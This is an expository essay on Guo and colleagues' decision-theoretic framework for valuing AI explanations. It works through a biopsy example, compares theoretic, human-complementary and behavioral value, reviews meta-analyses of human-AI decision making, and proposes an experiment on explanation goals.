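A decision task in this framework has possible states of the world, such as whether a patient is ill, and possible actions, such as ordering a biopsy. The user's goal enters as a utility function u(a, s), which gives the value of taking action a when the state is s. Anything that carries information about the state is a signal. Its value is the gain in expected utility for an ideal reasoner, who knows how likely each state is given each signal and always picks the best action:

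Value of signal = E[max E(u | signal)] − max E(u)

Each maximum is over the available actions. The reasoner can choose an action after seeing the signal in the first term, but must choose a single action for all cases in the last term.

In Guo and colleagues' biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and waiting scores e, a number between 0 and 1. A biopsy is therefore the better choice whenever the risk of disease is above e. Suppose a scan splits patients into two equal groups, one with a 70 percent risk and the other with 10 percent, so the average risk is 40 percent.

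If e is 0.5, a doctor without the scan does best by waiting with every patient, for a utility of 0.5. With the scan, she orders biopsies for the high-risk group, for an average utility of 0.7, and waits with the others, for a utility of 0.5. The overall average is 0.6, so the scan is worth 0.10. The table shows the same calculation for other values of e.

| e | Best choice without the scan | Utility without the scan | Utility with the scan | Value of the scan |
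|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Biopsy for everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Either | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | Wait with everyone | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | Wait with everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

At e = 0.8, even a 70 percent risk is too low to justify a biopsy, so the scan can't change what the doctor does. The example simplifies by giving waiting the same value, e, whether or not the patient is ill, although missing a disease is surely worse than sparing a healthy patient a procedure.

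Researchers often don't know the user's utility function, so Guo and colleagues suggest calculating a signal's value at every threshold and taking the lowest. In this example the lowest value is zero, as it would be for any signal that never makes the doctor almost certain. Comparing two signals at every threshold is more informative, because a signal that is never worse than the other is the safer choice whatever the user's goal.

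### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, which compare different reasoners with different information. For example, suppose that e is 0.5 and that the facts of each case, including the scan, can separate patients only into groups with 70 and 10 percent risk. Given these facts and an AI's prediction but no explanation, doctors order biopsies for 80 percent of the high-risk patients and 20 percent of the low-risk ones. Half of all patients then have a biopsy, and 58 percent of those are ill, so the average utility is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.54. With an explanation, the doctors order biopsies for 90 percent of the high-risk patients and 10 percent of the low-risk ones, which raises the average to 0.57.

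| Value | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner with all the facts of each case, against one who knows only the average risk | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | An ideal reasoner with all the facts, against one who sees only people's decisions made without the explanation | 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 |
| Behavioral | People with the explanation, against people without it | 0.57 − 0.54 = 0.03 |

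The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of a given task. It measures how much people could gain from telling cases apart, and if it is close to zero, the task is a poor test of any explanation. The human-complementary value measures how much useful information people's decisions don't yet reflect. Researchers can estimate both before they show anyone an explanation. The behavioral value requires an experiment, ideally one that assigns explanations at random. In the example, the explanation achieved half of the available improvement, and reporting that share is more informative than reporting only the gain of 0.03.

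The human-complementary value can mislead when people misuse what they know. Suppose doctors biopsy all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones. Their average utility is only 0.30. An ideal reasoner who saw their decisions could do the opposite and reach 0.60, so the human-complementary value would be zero, even though a good explanation could help these doctors a lot. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioral value can exceed the theoretic value when people do worse than someone who knows only the average risk. They take this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling people the average risk would already help.

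### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who has both. Call the facts of the case x, the prediction ŷ and the explanation z. Since z is a fixed function of x and ŷ, someone who has x and ŷ can compute z, and seeing it does not change the probability of any state:

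P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

The best action therefore stays the same. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell: if one can produce signal B by processing signal A, without learning anything more about the state, then A is at least as valuable as B for every decision. An ideal reasoner can add the explanation by computing it or remove it by ignoring it, so the signals with and without it have equal value. By the same argument, even the AI's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's inputs.

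No real doctor knows how often each possible scan occurs with each disease. Explanations of this kind can help people only because people are limited, and Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Some people miss information in the facts, and an explanation may make the relevant part easier to see. Others understand the risks but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether to follow the AI. Someone who knows nothing about the subject or the model can't use an explanation in either way and needs to be given the information directly, for example as the probability that the AI is right.

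The proof assumes that the reasoner has every input the model used. In the mistyped income case, this assumption fails if the officer can't see the figure the model received. The weights would then be valuable even to an ideal reasoner.

Guo and colleagues also use the framework to reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. A warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't let a doctor verify any single answer, but it may lead her to rely on something she knows and the AI doesn't. This works only if she has such knowledge. In the maze studies, an explanation that let people verify the AI's answer was probably more useful than a general warning.

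### Applying the framework to real studies

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in which accuracy was the utility. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their decisions without explanations contained little information, so there was much to gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

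This suggests that checking a task beforehand could help researchers avoid experiments that can't succeed. But both studies were already complete, so the framework has yet to predict the result of a new one. The fake-review results also raise a problem that the three values don't solve. Highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, and the confidence intervals for random and real highlights overlap considerably. Random highlights carry no information about the review, so much of the benefit of highlighting may have come from other effects, such as closer attention to the text or greater willingness to follow the AI.

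The basic utility function depends only on the action and the state, so two explanations that lead to the same decisions have equal value even if one takes ten seconds to read and the other takes five minutes. One could correct this by subtracting the value of what the user could otherwise do with that time. If the explanation in the biopsy example takes an extra minute, its gain of 0.03 outweighs the added time only if a second is worth less than 0.0005 units of utility. Without a term for reading time, the framework can represent many explanation goals but not the task goal of saving time.

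A fixed utility function can also omit something the user cares about. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a reader imagines a loan officer who learns that the AI rejected an applicant because being trans made the applicant's job less secure, and who then approves the loan. If utility counts only repayments, the explanation may have made the decision worse, but the officer might reasonably refuse to deny someone a loan because employers discriminate. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified.

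### What the meta-analyses found

To show that explanations often fail to help, Guo and colleagues cite *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that found no significant gain in decision quality from explanations. They describe it as covering 370 studies, but it covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. This comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so it is weaker evidence than experiments that assign explanations at random. It also averages over whatever goals the researchers gave people, so if explanations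 helped with some goals and hindered others, the effects could cancel.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, separating experiments by whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better, but this estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Feedback might help people learn which signs in an explanation indicate a mistake. None of the experiments varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the result.

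Findings may also differ for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. The improvement over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The result also doesn't show that people caught more errors, since following a good AI more often would produce the same improvement.

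### An experiment that varies both goals

Researchers could adapt the loan example to vary explanation goals and task goals in one experiment. All participants would see the same refused applications, each with a payslip and the AI's recommendation. A mistyped income would have caused a quarter of the refusals. Half of the participants would verify the refusals, by upholding or reopening each one, and half would advise the applicants on what to change. Within each half, some would lose points for every second they took. Each participant would get the recommendation alone, with weights, or with a counterfactual. Researchers would assign participants at random to the 12 resulting groups.

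The advising task would be trivial if people could copy the counterfactual, so each file should list the changes the applicant can manage, and some counterfactuals should propose a change that isn't on the list. Researchers could score the advice by rerunning the model with the change each person suggests, using only the files without typing errors.

Participants also need to know how they will be scored. Hullman objects in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that many studies give people one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse their answers with a different one. People who sensibly hurried to save time would then look careless. Practice files with feedback would give everyone a chance to learn what a mistyped income looks like in the weights.

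Before the main experiment, the researchers should calculate the theoretic value of both tasks and run a pilot without explanations. This would guard against near-chance accuracy like that in CUE's own study. The experiment itself should measure:

- **Decisions**, separately for correct and mistaken refusals, so that greater reliance on the AI doesn't pass for better checking.
- **Time and gaze**, to show how long people read and whether they looked at the weights, the counterfactual or the payslip.
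- **Beliefs**, meaning how likely people think it is that a refusal is mistaken. Hullman recommends such questions because they separate people who missed the information from people who had it but didn't act on it.
- **Memory** of the explanation, tested after the last file.

A question about beliefs could make people think harder, as thinking aloud may do, so researchers should ask it of only a randomly chosen part of each group.

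The main result would be the behavioral value of each explanation under each combination of goals, with and without the charge for time. If explanation goals matter as the loan example suggests, weights should help more with verifying and counterfactuals more with advising. If the cost of time matters, people who pay for each second should read less, and explanations that take long to use should lose much of their value for them. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, four groups of 100 people would be enough to estimate the effect of explanation goals with a standard error of 3 points. At that group size, all 12 groups would need 1,200 people.

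Researchers could also use the gaze records to test CUE's claim that goals affect what users believe by directing their attention. If the claim is right, differences in where verifiers and advisers looked should explain any differences in what they believed.
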